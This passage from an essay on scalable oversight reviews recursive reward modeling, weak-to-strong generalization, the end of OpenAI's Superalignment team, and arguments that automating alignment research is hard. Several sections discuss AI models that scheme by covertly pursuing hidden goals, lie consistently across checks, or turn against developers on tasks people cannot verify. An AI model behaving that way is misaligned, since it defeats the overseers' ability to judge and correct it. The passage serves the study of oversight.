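judgments, where $p$ is the average accuracy. Suppose the first level of help raises accuracy from 60% to 75%. About 160 judgments per group will detect this. If the second level adds three points more, the number is about 3,200 per group. At ten minutes per judgment, the two groups together would spend more than 1,000 hours. (The accuracies are invented, but the one experiment that gave people second-level critiques found changes of a few points, with too few questions to tell them from chance.)

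OpenAI limited the experiments in both of its critique projects because of cost, but the sums are small for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing. It paid for nearly a thousand hours of reading to evaluate its book summaries. Cost may well have stopped university researchers, but a large laboratory that doesn't run such an experiment has probably decided that its money is better spent elsewhere.

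### A rival method and the end of a team

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), from an OpenAI group that included Leike and Wu, explored one competing idea by asking what happens if nobody improves the judgments. The group trained a strong model on the labels of a weaker one, which stood in for a person supervising a superhuman system. The strong model might copy the weaker model's mistakes, or it might work out what the weaker model was trying to label and label it better.

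The researchers measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{strong model with weak labels} - \text{weak model}}{\text{strong model with correct labels} - \text{weak model}}.$$

If the weak model scores 60%, the strong model trained on its labels 75%, and the strong model trained on correct labels 85%, the PGR is 15/25, or 60%. Strong models consistently beat their weak teachers. When training also reinforced its own confident answers, GPT-4 came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks while learning from a model about as capable as GPT-2. But simple training usually recovered only about 10% of the gap when the task was to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred. Reward models make this kind of prediction, so the method worked worst on the task for which recursive reward modeling would most have needed it.

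Hase writes in *Scalable Reward Learning* that scalable oversight tries to "improve our evaluation ability", while weak-to-strong generalization tries to "just generalize correctly". Leike suggests using both in *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. Developers would collect human preferences made with AI assistance, use weak-to-strong methods to train the most powerful available model on them as a reward model, and train agents against it. He dislikes relying on generalization alone because developers would be taking a "leap of faith" on tasks they could not check. A superhuman model could recognize those tasks and use them to turn against the developers.

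The same post gives recursive reward modeling a more modest role than the 2018 proposal did. It lists the method as one of several consistency checks, alongside interpretability and asking the same question in different ways. The check is whether a model's behavior agrees with the critiques and explanations it gives when it acts as a helper. Leike argues that a model facing enough such checks must either tell the truth or lie with extraordinary consistency.

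His goal had also become narrower. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, from December 2022, he gave up on a once-and-for-all solution and proposed a "minimal viable product", an AI system that does alignment research. People would then have to judge alignment research, not everything a superhuman system might do. A few months later, in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) said he had ideas about how to make progress but no solutions.

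OpenAI made this goal official in July 2023, when it set up a Superalignment team under Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, with a four-year deadline and a promised 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023) introduced Leike as having worked on RLHF and recursive reward modeling for four years at DeepMind before he joined OpenAI in early 2021. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, saying it would spread the work across its other research groups. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI published the CriticGPT paper about six weeks later.

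No one involved has said that the second step would have followed if the team had survived, and the team had been working on weak-to-strong generalization as well as critics. Leike joined Anthropic in the same month to continue work on scalable oversight. If his account of 2025 is right, the subject had researchers and attention at Anthropic but still made little progress on the tasks that matter most. Few people worked on it elsewhere. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that most alignment researchers used methods that would predictably fail once people could no longer supervise the models.

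Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), he, Cotra and Mark Xu consider having AI systems help people understand a situation well enough to judge it. They describe a worst case in which ordinary training gives a model ways of predicting the world that no team of people and AI helpers would discover by doing science. The helpers then cannot bring the person up to the model's level, however many there are. The paper argues only that this could happen and does not estimate how often it would.

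### Whether fuzzy tasks need decomposition

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, make the most detailed recent argument that something like the 2018 proposal is still needed and still unproven. Irving, who had proposed debate, is a co-author, and Leike commented on a draft. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to show that the next is safe. That research would produce an estimate of the probability that the next model is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden objective.

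Some of this research is crisp, like writing the code for an experiment, and some is fuzzy, meaning it has no clear criteria for success. People can easily judge some fuzzy tasks, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus, but their judgment is systematically wrong on others. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research has many tasks that people misjudge in this way. Researchers can't safely test whether a dangerous model would betray its developers by giving it the chance, so they have to test something else, such as honesty on a set of questions, and then decide how much they can infer about the danger from the result. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the same institute, also points to the lack of tasks with safe feedback from real outcomes.

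Training agents on human approval would not solve this, because people can approve of incorrect research. The two remaining options are to train on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over, or to improve the judgments. The first option may end up needing the second, because checking whether the skill has carried over requires a way to judge the hard task.

Decomposition is the main way to improve the judgments, but Bowkis and colleagues see two gaps in it. First, they argue, recursive reward modeling, debate and iterated amplification all assume that one person can judge each of the smallest pieces clearly and correctly. But a piece might be how relevant an experiment on one model is to whether another is scheming, and experts will disagree about that. Splitting still helps if the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, but it is an open question whether they are for this kind of research.

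The second gap is in putting the pieces back together. Suppose ten studies each test whether a new model is scheming. Each has a 90% chance of a reassuring result if the model is safe and a 30% chance if it is scheming, and before the studies the two possibilities look equally likely. If all ten results are reassuring and independent, the odds in favor of safety are

$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.3}\right)^{10} \approx 59{,}000 \text{ to } 1.$$

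Now suppose that all ten studies rest on one assumption about how models work. There is a 10% chance that it is false, and in that case every study gives a reassuring result whatever the model is like. The odds become

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.9^{10} + 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.3^{10} + 0.1} \approx 4 \text{ to } 1,$$

which leaves about a one in five chance that the model is scheming. (The numbers are invented.) No single study needs to contain a mistake. A person who reads ten accurate helper reports can still be wildly overconfident, and existing protocols have no satisfactory method for finding what the reports share. The problem gets worse when copies of one model do all the research.

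Bowkis and colleagues propose testing non-experts on questions that experts can answer, as in sandwiching, or using research problems solved after a model's training data ends. They also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. The score would be how well a second agent could predict the original research's conclusions from these studies alone. People would then have less to check and fewer hidden connections to miss.

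A commenter on the LessWrong summary *Automated alignment is harder than you think* objected that people do not trust research by AI agents as much as their own. They know that some of it is bad, so they will discount all of it, and millions of AI-written papers might move opinion only as much as thousands of human ones. On this view, lost productivity is a bigger problem than false confidence. This is plausible for errors that people expect, but readers can't tell how much to discount research for a shared assumption that nobody has noticed. Another commenter, who works on verifying physical AI systems, thought that engineers could measure how well tests cover the situations that matter, leaving less to judgment, but conceded that this doesn't help combine correlated evidence.

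A different answer is to begin with research whose results can be tested. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is most hopeful about work that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods, and would use much of it to help automate the rest safely. Four months before the May 2026 paper, Leike had similarly argued that much alignment research already has a metric to improve, such as PGR or the score from automated audits, and that agents could make up for poor taste by trying many ideas and repeating the promising experiments. A commenter replied that PGR can certainly be computed but doesn't capture the hard problem it is meant to represent.

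An experiment published in August 2026 supports the hopeful side, at least for work that can be measured. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Anthropic reports that AI agents found training methods that reduced ten known alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy. These methods did better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers, each with at least a year in technical AI safety and a paper on the failure in question. The best method also worked on a model 4.5 times as large. But the paper says that its results cover only problems measurable with public benchmarks or automated audits. Citing Bowkis and colleagues, it warns that they may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.
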